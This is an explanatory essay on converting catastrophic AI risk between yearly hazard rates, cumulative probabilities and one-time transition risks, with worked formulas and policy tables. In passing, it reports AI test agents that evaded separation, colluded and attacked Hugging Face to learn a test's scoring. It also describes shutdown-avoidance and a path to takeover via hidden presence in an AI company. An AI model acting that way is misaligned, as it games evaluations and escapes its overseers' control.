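# Stating catastrophic AI risk as a yearly hazard, a cumulative probability or a one-time transition risk

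## What are the three ways of stating the risk?

Researchers who study existential risk define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Many of them count advanced artificial intelligence (AI) among the most likely causes, and they try to estimate the probability that it will lead to such a catastrophe.

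The risk of an AI catastrophe can be stated as a probability up to some date ("10% by 2100"), a rate per unit of time ("1% a month"), or the risk from a single dangerous change ("10% that the arrival of superhuman AI ends in catastrophe"). Converting one form to another requires a formula and usually an assumption about when the danger comes.

A cumulative probability is the chance that the catastrophe happens at any time within a stated period, called the time horizon. A 30% chance of rain today is a cumulative probability, because it covers rain at any hour of the day. The figure needs a horizon, since 10% by next year and 10% by 2100 describe very different situations. Even with a horizon, it doesn't show whether the danger comes early or late in the period, or how much danger remains afterwards. A 10% chance by 2100 is consistent with a world that is almost perfectly safe from 2050 onwards,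 or one in which the danger is still rising at the end of the century.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) uses a monthly hazard rate to describe the danger that humans irreversibly lose control over AI. An 80-year-old's chance of dying within the year is conditional in the same way, because it is calculated only among people who have reached 80. A hazard rate does not specify how long the exposure lasts or whether the rate stays constant. At a constant 1% a year, the total risk is about 3% over three years and about 95% over three centuries.

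Transition risk is the danger of making a change, however long the change takes. It is a probability with no unit of time, like the 2% risk of dying that a surgeon might quote for an operation. It does not cover whether or when the transition happens, or how safe life is afterward.

### State risk and transition risk

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the underlying distinction between state risks, which come from being in a certain condition, and step risks, which come from moving from one condition to another. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Bostrom with the idea but lists an earlier mention by Beckstead (2013) in *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord adopted the distinction in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020). His main change,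 as Binder (2021) notes in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was to replace the term "step risk" with "transition risk".

Asteroid impact is a clear example of a state risk, which builds up the longer we are exposed to it. As long as nobody can deflect asteroids, the chance that one of a given size hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029, because there is one more year in which it can. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reports Ord's estimate that the chance of an existential catastrophe is about 1 in 1,000,000 per century from asteroids and about 1 in 10,000 per century from all natural causes together.

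A constant hazard rate suits asteroids well. *Stable and Unstable Risks*, a forum post, describes their danger as more or less the same every year, unlike human-made dangers, which fluctuate. A commenter objected that the estimated risk would jump if astronomers found an asteroid on a collision course, and would drop again if someone deflected it. That seems right, and it applies to hazard rates generally, because a hazard rate is a probability given what people know. New information can change it even when the asteroids' paths stay the same.

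State risks can also be man-made, and they can vary over time. Living with nuclear weapons is a state risk, and the hazard was surely higher during the Cuban missile crisis than in a quiet year.

Gan illustrates transition risk with a climbing expedition, in which each day spent high on the mountain is dangerous, and so is each stretch climbed. A rest day adds a day of exposure to storms but leaves the hard pitch above the camp just as hard. Gan's model combines both dangers in a single hazard rate, with one term for every month spent with AI of a given capability and another for every unit of capability gained. A hazard rate differs from state risk because it can describe any danger that unfolds in time, including a transition, which appears as a spike. The distinction between state and transition risk is whether the danger comes from time passing or from making the change.

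The distinction between state and transition risks also affects how fast to move. Andy Fitch, interviewing Ord about the book for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, described state risks as those to meet as fast as possible and transition risks as those to manage as sustainably as possible. The EA Forum entry has a more cautious position on transition risks. It gives a reason to end a state risk soon, other things being equal, but no general presumption for or against postponing or prolonging a transition, because that depends on the particular danger. The entry lists AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step (transition) risk, but other writers dispute this classification.

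### From a rate to a probability

If the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance over two years is 1.99%. The second year's 1% applies only to the 99% of cases in which humanity got through the first year, so it adds 0.99 percentage points. At 50% a year, the two-year chance is 50% plus half of the remaining 50%, or 75%, whereas adding the two yearly chances would give 100%.

Cumulative risk is easier to calculate from the chance of survival, because yearly chances of survival multiply. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of surviving ten years is 0.99^10, or about 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance of catastrophe. The table compares this method with adding up the yearly risks.

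| Chance each year | Ten years added up | Actual chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 10% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 40.1% |
| 10% | 100% | 65.1% |
| 20% | 200% | 89.3% |

Adding up small yearly risks gives nearly the right cumulative probability, because humanity will almost certainly survive each year to face the next year's risk. If the yearly risks are large, the sum is too high, because much of the risk counted for later years falls in futures where the catastrophe has already happened.

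Multiplying year by year works when the chance for each year is known. For a rate that changes from moment to moment there is a general formula. Write λ(t) for the hazard rate at time t. Adding it up over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H:

H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds

For a constant rate this is just the rate times the length of the period. The probability of surviving to time t is then

S(t) = exp(−H(t)),

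where exp(−H) stands for the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −H. The cumulative probability of catastrophe is whatever remains:

P(t) = 1 − exp(−H(t))

The exponential comes from the same multiplication as before, applied to very short slices of the period. The chance of surviving one slice is 1 − x, where x is the hazard rate times the length of the slice. Because x is tiny, 1 − x is almost exactly exp(−x). Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product of the survival chances is a single exponential whose exponent is minus the summed hazard.

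So hazards, unlike probabilities, can be added exactly at any size. In Gan's example, the hazard is 0.01 a month for twelve months, so the cumulative hazard H is 0.12 and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11%. The two numbers are close at that size, but the gap widens as H grows. A cumulative hazard of 1 gives a probability of 63%, and a probability of 75% requires a cumulative hazard of 1.386. H can rise without limit, while the probability always stays below 100%.

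A hazard rate can be larger than 1, which looks like a mistake to anyone who reads it as a probability. It is a rate, like a car's speed, and a car can travel at 100 kilometres an hour without driving for an hour. Gan's scenario ends with a hazard of 1.20 a month. If the hazard stayed at that level for a month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be 70%, not 120%.

Two phrases are easy to misread. "1% a month" may mean a 1% probability in each month, which comes to 11.4% over a year, or a hazard rate of 0.01, which comes to 11.3%. The difference is negligible at that level, but a figure of 1.20 a month makes sense only as a hazard rate, because a probability cannot exceed 1. "Cumulative risk" is also ambiguous. In the economics paper *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), it means the area under the hazard rate curve, H. Many other works, including *How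 Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, use similar words for the probability.

### From a probability back to a rate

As an illustration, suppose the chance of catastrophe within ten years is 10%. The chance of survival is then 0.9, and the cumulative hazard is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, where ln is the natural logarithm. Dividing by ten gives a hazard rate of about 1.05% a year. If the same rate holds for 75 years, the cumulative hazard is 0.79 and the chance of catastrophe is about 55%.

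Dividing by ten is correct only if every year is equally dangerous, and "10% within ten years" does not support that assumption. The four patterns in the next table all give 10% over the decade.

| When the danger comes | Chance in the first year | Chance within ten years | Chance within 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hazard rate throughout | 1.05% | 10% | 55% |
| Rate starts at zero and keeps climbing steadily | 0.1% | 10% | 99.7% |
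| Rate halves every year | 5.1% | 10% | 10% |
| One transition in year seven, no danger otherwise | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The ten-year figure alone is consistent with a 75-year risk of 10% or with near certainty. A second figure for a longer horizon would help, but it would not always distinguish the cases. The halving rate and the single transition give the same risk at both horizons, but the halving rate puts half of the danger in the first year, while the single transition leaves six safe years in which to prepare.

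Gan's scenario shows how far an average hazard can be from the hazard at a particular time. It uses an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that going at full speed from AI that automates programming to AI that dominates top human experts would take 18 months and carry a 75% probability of catastrophe. Spread evenly, that is a hazard of 0.077 a month. But Gan assumes that the danger rises steeply with capability, so the hazard starts at 0.0047 a month and ends at 1.20, with three quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last three months. The average is about sixteen times the hazard on the first day and about a sixteenth of the hazard on the last. The steepness is Gan's assumption, not a measurement, and the 75% is equally compatible with a flat rate.

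Converting a transition risk into a cumulative probability requires the chance that the transition happens within the horizon. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* divides AI risk in this way, into how likely superhuman AI is to arrive this century and how likely a catastrophe is once it has. Suppose a transition carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and has a 50% chance of happening within ten years. If the catastrophe would follow immediately, the cumulative probability for the decade is 10%. A longer horizon raises this figure because the transition is more likely to have happened by then, but the figure never exceeds 20% if the danger ends with the transition. Whether the danger ends there is a separate question, and someone could accept the 20% risk but think the danger would continue. The paper argues that it would end because a superhuman AI with the right goals could prevent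 all further existential risks.

The chance of surviving both a yearly hazard and a one-time transition is the product of the chances of surviving each. For example, if the world waits 20 years at a background risk of 0.1% a year and then goes through a transition with a 10% risk, its chance of survival is about 0.98 × 0.9, or 88.2%, so the total risk is about 11.8%.

### Rates that never fall to zero

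If the hazard rate stays constant at any level above zero, the cumulative hazard H grows without limit and the probability of survival falls towards zero, so catastrophe is eventually certain. The same is true if the rate varies but never drops below some minimum above zero.

Ord gives an example in *The Precipice*, quoted in *What is existential security*, a forum post about the book. If humanity brought existential risk down to 1% a century and kept it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average. If it instead cut the risk by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81% and so on, it would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, because the risks would never add up to more than 10%. The risk this century is 1% in both cases.

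Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that long-run survival is possible if and only if the area under the hazard curve is finite. The hazard rate must fall towards zero, but that is not sufficient, because it can fall too slowly. In one of their examples, technology makes the world more dangerous while safety measures improve, and the hazard rate at time t is (1 + t) raised to the power k − 2, where k measures how fast technology advances. If k is below 1, the area is finite. If k is 1.5, the rate still falls for ever, reaching a tenth of its starting level by t = 99, but the area grows without limit and the probability of long-run survival is zero.

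A constant yearly risk can take a very long time to add up if it is low enough. *What is existential security* makes this point against Ord's demand that risk keep falling. If the last stars die in a trillion years, a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year adds up to only about 1% by then. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural hazards pose a risk of less than 1 in 870,000 a year. If the risk stayed at that upper limit, humanity would have an even chance of lasting another 600,000 years, compared with 69 years at 1% a year.

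## Is the danger from AI a one-time event or a continuing exposure?

A 10% risk of catastrophe from AI this century could be nearly all the risk humanity will ever face from AI, or more could follow in later centuries. The answer depends on how AI would cause a catastrophe, and on what the world would be like after this century if none occurred.

### The case for a transition risk

Most arguments for a one-time danger concern the first superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. If its goals differed from what its makers intended, it might be able to stop them from correcting the mistake. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, names two claims behind this fear. The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a highly intelligent system won't necessarily have good goals.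 The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. In Nick Bostrom's best-known illustration, a superintelligence whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible kills everyone, because people might switch it off and because it can turn their bodies into paperclips.

Both claims apply to the second superintelligence as much as to the first. The first differs because people would have nothing of equal ability on their side if it were hostile. If it turned out well, it could check the designs of its successors, look for dangerous projects elsewhere and help defend against them. On this view, the hazard rate stays close to zero until a system can overpower humanity, then rises sharply, and soon falls back if humanity survives.

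*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. It rejects a comparison with Russian roulette, because declining to play is safe, while declining surgery leaves the patient to die of the illness. The surgery comparison therefore includes both a transition risk from the operation and a state risk from the illness, which continues for as long as the patient waits.

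The EA Forum entry on state and step risks concludes that most existential risk probably comes from entering new conditions, because natural risks tend to be state risks, human-made risks tend to be step risks, and the human-made risks are much larger in total. That inference looks weak, since some human-made risks, such as nuclear weapons, are state risks.

### The case for a continuing danger

Nuclear history contains both kinds of risk. In 1946 physicists investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. This was a pure transition risk, because the first explosion would show whether the danger was real. They correctly concluded that it would not happen. Michael Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) compares this with the mistaken calculation for the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb, whose designers expected a blast of 6 megatons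 and got 15 because they had misjudged how one isotope of lithium would behave.

The danger from nuclear arsenals, by contrast, continued after the first successful test. Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks the nuclear threat has only paused, though some people consider it over. No country has used nuclear weapons in war for 81 years, but the remaining warheads could destroy every city of more than 100,000 people, and on at least two occasions a single person's decision prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange. Nielsen asks whether this period without nuclear war will last another 81 years, or another thousand.

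AI could follow the same course. Misuse, for example, remains possible for as long as capable systems and people who want to do harm both exist, even if no AI system has goals of its own. Nielsen cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent a few hundred dollars on further training to make an openly available language model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Developers cannot recall a published model, so each release adds to the exposure.

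The number of people who could cause a catastrophe may also be growing. In Nielsen's account, nobody could have threatened humanity with extinction in 1900. By 1960 the great powers plausibly could, but only by spending a sizeable share of the world's resources. In 2026 bioengineering puts world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller groups at much lower cost. If that is right, AI is adding to a state risk that was already rising.

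Each new model also brings new danger, because a company that has made one AI system safe must do it again for the next, which will be more capable and may fail in new ways. Each release would be a small transition, and the risk would accumulate over many releases as a yearly hazard does over many years. If each new generation had a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, twenty generations would carry a total risk of about 18%.

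In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from Redwood Research and METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' records. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The incident shows that exposure begins when a company runs such systems in large numbers, even for a test and without superintelligence. It does not measure the existential hazard, because nobody knows how often such an incident would lead to something irreversible. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026)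 that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier. This percentage is Cotra's judgement of how close the incident came to a takeover, not the probability of one. Cotra wrote that agents would still have to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company, draw in more capable models, and gain control of the company's work before they could seize power from governments.

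### Raising a sail

Two commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, Owen and titotal, disagreed about whether the danger from AI is a one-time event or a continuing exposure. They were commenting on a summary of the philosopher David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), which criticises common calculations of the value of reducing existential risk.

Owen thought that most AI risk was a transition risk, like a sailor's risk of falling overboard while raising the sail, rather than a state risk, like the risk of falling overboard at any moment. The transition has to happen only once, and some of the danger comes from the possibility that people will rush it. Owen argued that it would be confused to conclude that the risk will stay high forever just because nobody knows when people will attempt the transition.

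The numerical version of the example assumes that raising the sail carries a 50% risk, that the boat is otherwise safe, and that nobody has any idea when the attempt will come. Owen represented this ignorance with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far. After one century without an attempt, the rule gives a 1 in 3 chance of an attempt in the next century. After N more centuries without one, the chance for the following century is 1 in (3 + N).

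The risk of falling in over the next century is half of one third, or about 17%. The same rule gives a cumulative risk of about 42% over ten centuries and 49% over a hundred, and the total never passes 50%. Seen from today, the hundredth century adds only about 0.01%. But if the crew still hadn't raised the sail after ten more centuries, they would face a risk of nearly 4% in the century after that. Someone who looked only at the risk per century would struggle to name a date by which the boat is safe, even though everyone in the example knows that the danger ends once the sail is up. Owen therefore suggested debating the risk per transition and treating the date of the transition separately.

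titotal found the metaphor more confusing than helpful. Society has been moving from one condition to another throughout its existence, so calling AI a transition is no reason to expect safety afterwards. Anyone who thinks that the risk will drop by orders of magnitude and stay there should argue for that directly. The invention of nuclear weapons was certainly a transition, titotal wrote, but it left a permanent risk that goes up or down with geopolitical strategy. Why should later technologies be different?

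Owen agreed that nuclear risk is better understood as a state risk, and had never offered the sail as evidence that the danger would fall. titotal then asked whether a gradual decline in state risk would have the same effect on humanity's long-term prospects as a successful transition. Owen said it would, but that a transition was the more natural way to analyse a risk that might fall a long way after some event of unknown date.

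A third commenter questioned the nuclear example. The area that the world's arsenals could destroy has shrunk, so over a long enough period nuclear risk looks like a transition too. The commenter put the current risk of extinction from nuclear war at about 6 in a trillion a year. This figure excludes wars that some people survive but from which civilisation never recovers. Governments can also rebuild their arsenals, so the decline is a poor model for a danger that humanity passes through once.

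titotal's challenge seems to me to be the one that matters, and the metaphor cannot meet it.

Owen's arithmetic shows how to describe a danger that ends, but whether the danger from AI would end depends on what AI does to the world.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive path, a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event such as a takeover. On the accumulative path, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares the second path to climate change, in which each greenhouse gas emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

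A scenario set in 2040 shows how this might work. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and mass surveillance has worn away trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, people who no longer believe official information resist efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No single AI system in the story could have destroyed civilisation, and a society without the earlier damage might have survived the same attack.

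Kasirzadeh sketches the two paths as rising severity over time and does not give hazard rates, but each path implies one. On the decisive path, the rate stays near zero until superintelligence arrives and then jumps. If the arrival date is uncertain, the jump spreads into a long, low curve, as in Owen's example.

On the accumulative path, the hazard rate depends on how often severe shocks come and how likely each one is to cause an irreversible collapse. Suppose such shocks come once a decade on average, and each shock has a 1% chance of causing the collapse while institutions are strong. The hazard rate is then 0.1% a year. If disruption from AI steadily raises that chance to 30% over thirty years, the hazard rate climbs to 3% a year, even though shocks are no more frequent. The cumulative probability over the thirty years is about 37%, and most of the danger falls in the second half, so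 a quiet first decade would be little reassurance about the later years.

Some catastrophes might have no single trigger. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) includes the guess that, if highly capable AI turns out badly, the most likely form is a "hot mess", in which many factors combine and nobody can point to one event or cause. Such a catastrophe is hard to express as a hazard rate, which requires a specific time when it happens. The natural choice is the moment when recovery becomes impossible, but people living through that moment might not notice it. A cumulative probability is easier to apply because it requires only a judgement about whether humanity has lost its prospects by the end of the period.

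Whether a path to catastrophe is decisive or accumulative does not determine whether it is a transition risk or a state risk. If every new superintelligence could seize control, the danger would be decisive and would also continue. An accumulative danger could be temporary if society learned to cope with AI faster than AI disrupted it. *Catastrophic risks from unsafe AI* describes a pattern in which risk rises to a peak, then falls back towards its earlier level as protections catch up. In that pattern, the length of the dangerous period depends on the delay between a new threat and an adequate defence.

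One objection to the accumulative path is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as when the local outbreak of COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but a collapse is an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never rebuild, and interconnection does not explain why they wouldn't.

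Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh agrees that the complexity is real and answers that researchers should develop simulations and look for early warning signs. But Kasirzadeh acknowledges that how the feedback loops interact remains uncertain. Until researchers know more, any numerical hazard curve for the accumulative path, including the illustration above, rests on assumed numbers.

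### Would the danger end after the transition?

The hazard would fall to almost nothing only if a good first superintelligence led to good successors. Nielsen doubts that any society can settle this permanently, and points out that if AI systems replaced humanity, they would face the same problem with their own more powerful successors. The total risk from this recurring problem could still stay low if each generation were sufficiently safer than the one before, as in Ord's example of a risk that shrinks every century.

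Owen thought such a decline was possible partly because error-correcting codes exist. These add redundant information to a message so that a computer can detect and repair copying mistakes. With enough redundancy, the chance of an uncorrected error can become extremely small. AI systems might check one another in a similar way. But a code works best when errors are independent, and AI systems with similar training may share the same faults. A code also requires a definite original message to restore, and people do not have a complete statement of what they want from AI.

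For the danger to end, the people who control other AI systems would have to be unable or unwilling to cause a catastrophe. Nielsen expects that military organisations and companies will often have reasons to build versions with fewer safeguards, and compares making a powerful AI system safe to making matches safe. Societies dealt with fire by changing building materials, writing fire codes and installing alarms, not by redesigning matches. By 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Fire is still a state risk, and continual effort keeps it low.

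A superintelligence might supply much of that effort, but it might also discover new dangers faster than anyone could respond to them. Nielsen's greatest worry is that it will find "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could end humanity. Defence often depends on changes across a whole society, which institutions make slowly, and machines could make discoveries much faster. Nielsen does not claim to know that such recipes exist, though he thinks a superintelligence would very likely find them.

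Institutions that could limit these dangers would have to last and remain worth having. Nielsen notes that surveillance plays a large part in fire, aviation and nuclear safety, but that it also gives the people who watch power over everyone else. A permanent tyranny that prevented every dangerous project might itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost its prospects forever.

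If these conditions failed, developing superintelligence could be dangerous and leave the other dangers unchanged. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (Sandberg, 2017) suggests that humanity may want to put off such a transition indefinitely. The case for accepting a transition risk is stronger if success would reduce the remaining state risks.

There are also outcomes between complete safety and high danger. titotal asked why society could not settle at a low but significant risk, such as 1%. Owen replied that it might, but that humanity should not then expect a very long future. If the transition carries a 10% risk and each later century carries a 1% risk, the total risk after one century, including the transition, is 10.9%, so treating AI as a one-time danger is almost right. After a hundred centuries, the total is 67%, and most of it comes from the years after the transition.

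Nobody knows what the yearly hazard would be after a successful transition. A commenter on Ismam's *Existential risk modelling with continuous time Markov chains* pointed out that a model which ignores this uncertainty will overestimate how fast risk compounds. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 2% a year for ever or zero. The average is 1% a year, which would give a 63% risk over a century if it were the true rate. The actual chance of catastrophe is 43%, because there is no danger in half of the cases. If humanity survives the century, the estimated hazard for the following year falls to about 0.23%, even if nobody has made the world safer, because survival is evidence that the hazard is zero.

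## Which safety measures look best under each way of stating the risk?

A 20% risk of existential catastrophe over 50 years may call for a ten-year programme or for a permanent institution, depending on when the danger comes. Consider three imaginary worlds that each carry that 20% risk if nobody does anything about it:

- Constant hazard: the hazard rate is 0.446% a year, and it stays there after year 50.
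- Five dangerous years: the hazard rate is 4.46% a year in years 6 to 10 and zero at all other times.
- Single step: the world goes through one transition in year 10, which has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe however long it takes.

In all three, the cumulative hazard over the 50 years is 0.223. The table shows the chance of catastrophe under four policies, and over 500 years without any policy.

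| Policy | Constant hazard | Five dangerous years | Single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Programme that halves the hazard in years 1 to 10 | 18.2% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Permanent inspectorate that halves the hazard from year 11 | 12.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Slowdown that doubles the dangerous period, with no extra safety work | 20% | 36% | 20% |
| Five-year postponement, with research that cuts the transition hazard by 5% a year | 20% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
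| None, over 500 years | 89% | 20% | 20% |

In the worlds with five dangerous years or a single step, the ten-year programme covers all of the danger and cuts the cumulative hazard to 0.112, which leaves a risk of 10.6%. Under a constant hazard, only a fifth of the danger falls in the first ten years, so the programme removes a tenth of the total hazard and leaves a risk of 18.2%.

The inspectorate does best under a constant hazard, where it covers 40 of the 50 years and removes two fifths of the cumulative hazard. In the other two worlds, it opens after the danger has passed, so it does not reduce the risk.

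Halving the pace of development turns five dangerous years into ten. If each year is as dangerous as before, the chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, so the risk rises from 20% to 36%. If the slowdown also halves the danger of each year, the total stays at 20%. The results of formal models of development speed depend on how much of the yearly danger stays the same and how much falls with the pace. The single-step risk is 20% at any speed. Under a constant hazard, the danger lasts beyond year 50 with or without a slowdown, so the 50-year risk also stays at 20%.

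Postponing the transition helps only because research reduces the transition hazard by 5% a year in the meantime. After five years, 0.95^5, or about 77%, of that hazard remains, and the risk falls from 20% to 15.9%. Without the research, the transition would happen five years later at the same 20% risk. Postponement doesn't apply in the constant-hazard world, which has no transition.

The table leaves out other causes of catastrophe, which matter while the world waits. If a successful transition would end this background risk, a risk of about 1% a year over a five-year wait would be enough to cancel the benefit of the research. Bostrom thought the state risk of a world without advanced AI was low compared with the step risk from AI. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his book, this was a big reason he considered fast progress in computer hardware undesirable.

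### One-off projects and standing institutions

In the constant-hazard world, a 20% risk every 50 years compounds to 89.3% over 500 years. The ten-year programme barely lowers this, to 89.0%, while the inspectorate lowers it to 68.0%.

The horizon can therefore decide which policy looks better to someone who doesn't know whether the hazard is constant. Over 50 years, the programme lowers the expected risk more than the inspectorate does if the chance of a constant hazard is below about 63%. Over 500 years, it does so only if that chance is below about 31%. Someone who thinks a constant hazard is 50% likely would therefore choose the programme on the shorter horizon and the inspectorate on the longer one. How much the later centuries should count is a question about the value of the long-term future.

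The 68% figure also depends on the inspectorate staying effective for nearly five centuries. If a government closed it at the end of year 50, the 500-year risk would be 88.3%, only about one percentage point lower than if it had never existed. How long a reduction in risk lasts can matter as much as its size. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán lets persistence vary between measures.

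Ord told Fitch that managing existential risk will require new institutions, because humanity can't learn from an existential catastrophe. One suggestion was to reserve seats in the US Senate or the British House of Lords for people who represent future generations. These seats would suit a risk that persists from year to year, but would be of little use against a one-time transition that came before legislators had agreed to create them.

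The inspectorate in the table fails in two of the worlds because it opens late, not because it is permanent. If it had opened in year 1, it would have left a risk of 10.6% over 50 years in all three. What a delay costs depends on the world:

- Under a constant hazard, each year of delay adds about 0.2 percentage points to the 50-year risk.
- With five dangerous years, delay costs nothing until year 6, and then about 2 points a year.
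- With a single step, delay costs nothing until year 10, when the whole benefit disappears at once.

A government that sees no harm from its first few years of delay can't conclude that further delay is safe. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends evaluation standards, monitoring infrastructure and safety research as worthwhile investments under different forecasts. But some heads of leading AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and the paper warns that many of these preparations may not be ready by then.

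### Early work and better-informed work

The example assumes that a programme halves the hazard no matter when it runs. In practice, safety work may be more effective at some times than others. Ord (2014) sets out the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*.

The case for working late rests on what Ord calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then discover that another risk was more important, that regulation would have been more effective, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Had they spent that decade later, they would have had a better idea of what to work on.

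Several kinds of work, however, are more valuable when done early. One is checking whether the whole effort is going in the right direction, since a correction helps more the sooner it comes. Training and better organisation also bring benefits for longer if they come early. Resources invested early can grow. Ord estimated that invested money might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades, and that an early hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

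Ord was least certain about serial depth, the need to finish one stage of research before the next can start. No number of builders can put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth. A long chain of discoveries would likewise need an early start. Ord didn't know how early, but the examples from business suggested a couple of years at most.

Ord concluded that people should first build general-purpose resources, such as money, political influence and committed supporters, and leave most research on specific dangers until later. These resources stay useful even if a different problem turns out to matter most. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much early on. These were rough guesses. Some early research is still necessary to find out whether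 a risk is credible, win academic respect for the subject, and give a new movement something concrete to support.

The best choice of safety measures depends heavily on how far away the danger is. In 2014 Ord expected most of the AI risk to lie 25 to 35 years ahead, based on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher by 2050. Saving resources for later is a good plan if the risk comes from a single transition that everyone knows will happen in year 10. Under a constant yearly hazard, the same plan leaves the early years unprotected, and later work can't reduce the risk already run.

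The likely cause of a catastrophe can also depend on when it happens. The EA Forum post *Timing of existential risk mitigation* gives the example of climate change. If climate change has very large effects within a decade, the likely cause is an unforeseen feedback rather than the slow build-up of warming from industrial emissions. Reducing the near-term risk would therefore require different work from reducing the long-term risk.

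Over a shorter period, early research may have the advantage. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) returns to the 18-month scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe and asks when a company should do its safety research if it takes the extra computing power from its customers. Giving safety research a constant 14.8% of the company's computing power lowers the risk to 57.7%. If the company instead starts with more than a third of its computing power on safety and cuts the share to 5% by the halfway point in capability, the risk falls to 51.0% for the same total loss to customers. New capabilities arrive on the same dates under both plans, so the difference of 6.7 percentage points comes entirely from the timing.

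Early knowledge reduces total risk more in this model because it lowers all the hazard still to come, and little hazard remains near the end. Customers also lose less from early research because the company has fewer chips and weaker models then. Later research could be more valuable if stronger AI models made safety work much more productive, but Gan finds that productivity would have to rise more than about threefold over the period. That threshold depends on the model's assumptions, including that the value of customer services stays constant over time.

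Gan's earlier model, in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, comes closer to Ord's concern because it accounts for knowledge going out of date. It compares different starting dates for a 12-month pause for safety research. Starting at once is best even if research becomes three times as productive by the end. If half of the early knowledge also loses its value as AI advances, the best start moves to month 9.2. The pause then cuts the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate start. Waiting therefore gains about three points, but a company that waited too long could lose far more.

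### When nobody knows the date

If the single step is equally likely to come in any of the 50 years, the ten-year programme has a one in five chance of being in place when it happens, and leaves an average risk of 18.1%. The inspectorate has a four in five chance and leaves 12.4%. These figures are almost the same as under a constant hazard, where the two policies leave 18.2% and 12.5%. For someone choosing a policy today, a one-time danger with an unknown date looks much like a permanent one, as with Owen's sail, except that the inspectorate could close after the transition.

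Uncertainty about the date also strengthens the case for early research. Cotton-Barratt (2015) points out in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that only people working now can do anything about a danger that comes soon, while many people will be able to work on one that comes late. If each extra year of work adds less than the one before, a year of work is worth more against a danger that comes soon, because less work will be done on it in total.

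Cotton-Barratt compared work on AI arriving within 20 years (S, for soon) with work on AI arriving 20 to 70 years ahead (L, for later). Nobody knew how hard either problem was, so the model assumes that the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total resources. Doubling the resources then adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the field starts small or large, and one more unit of work is worth 1/r, where r is the total by the time AI arrives. The value of work on the early scenario, relative to the later one, is

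v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

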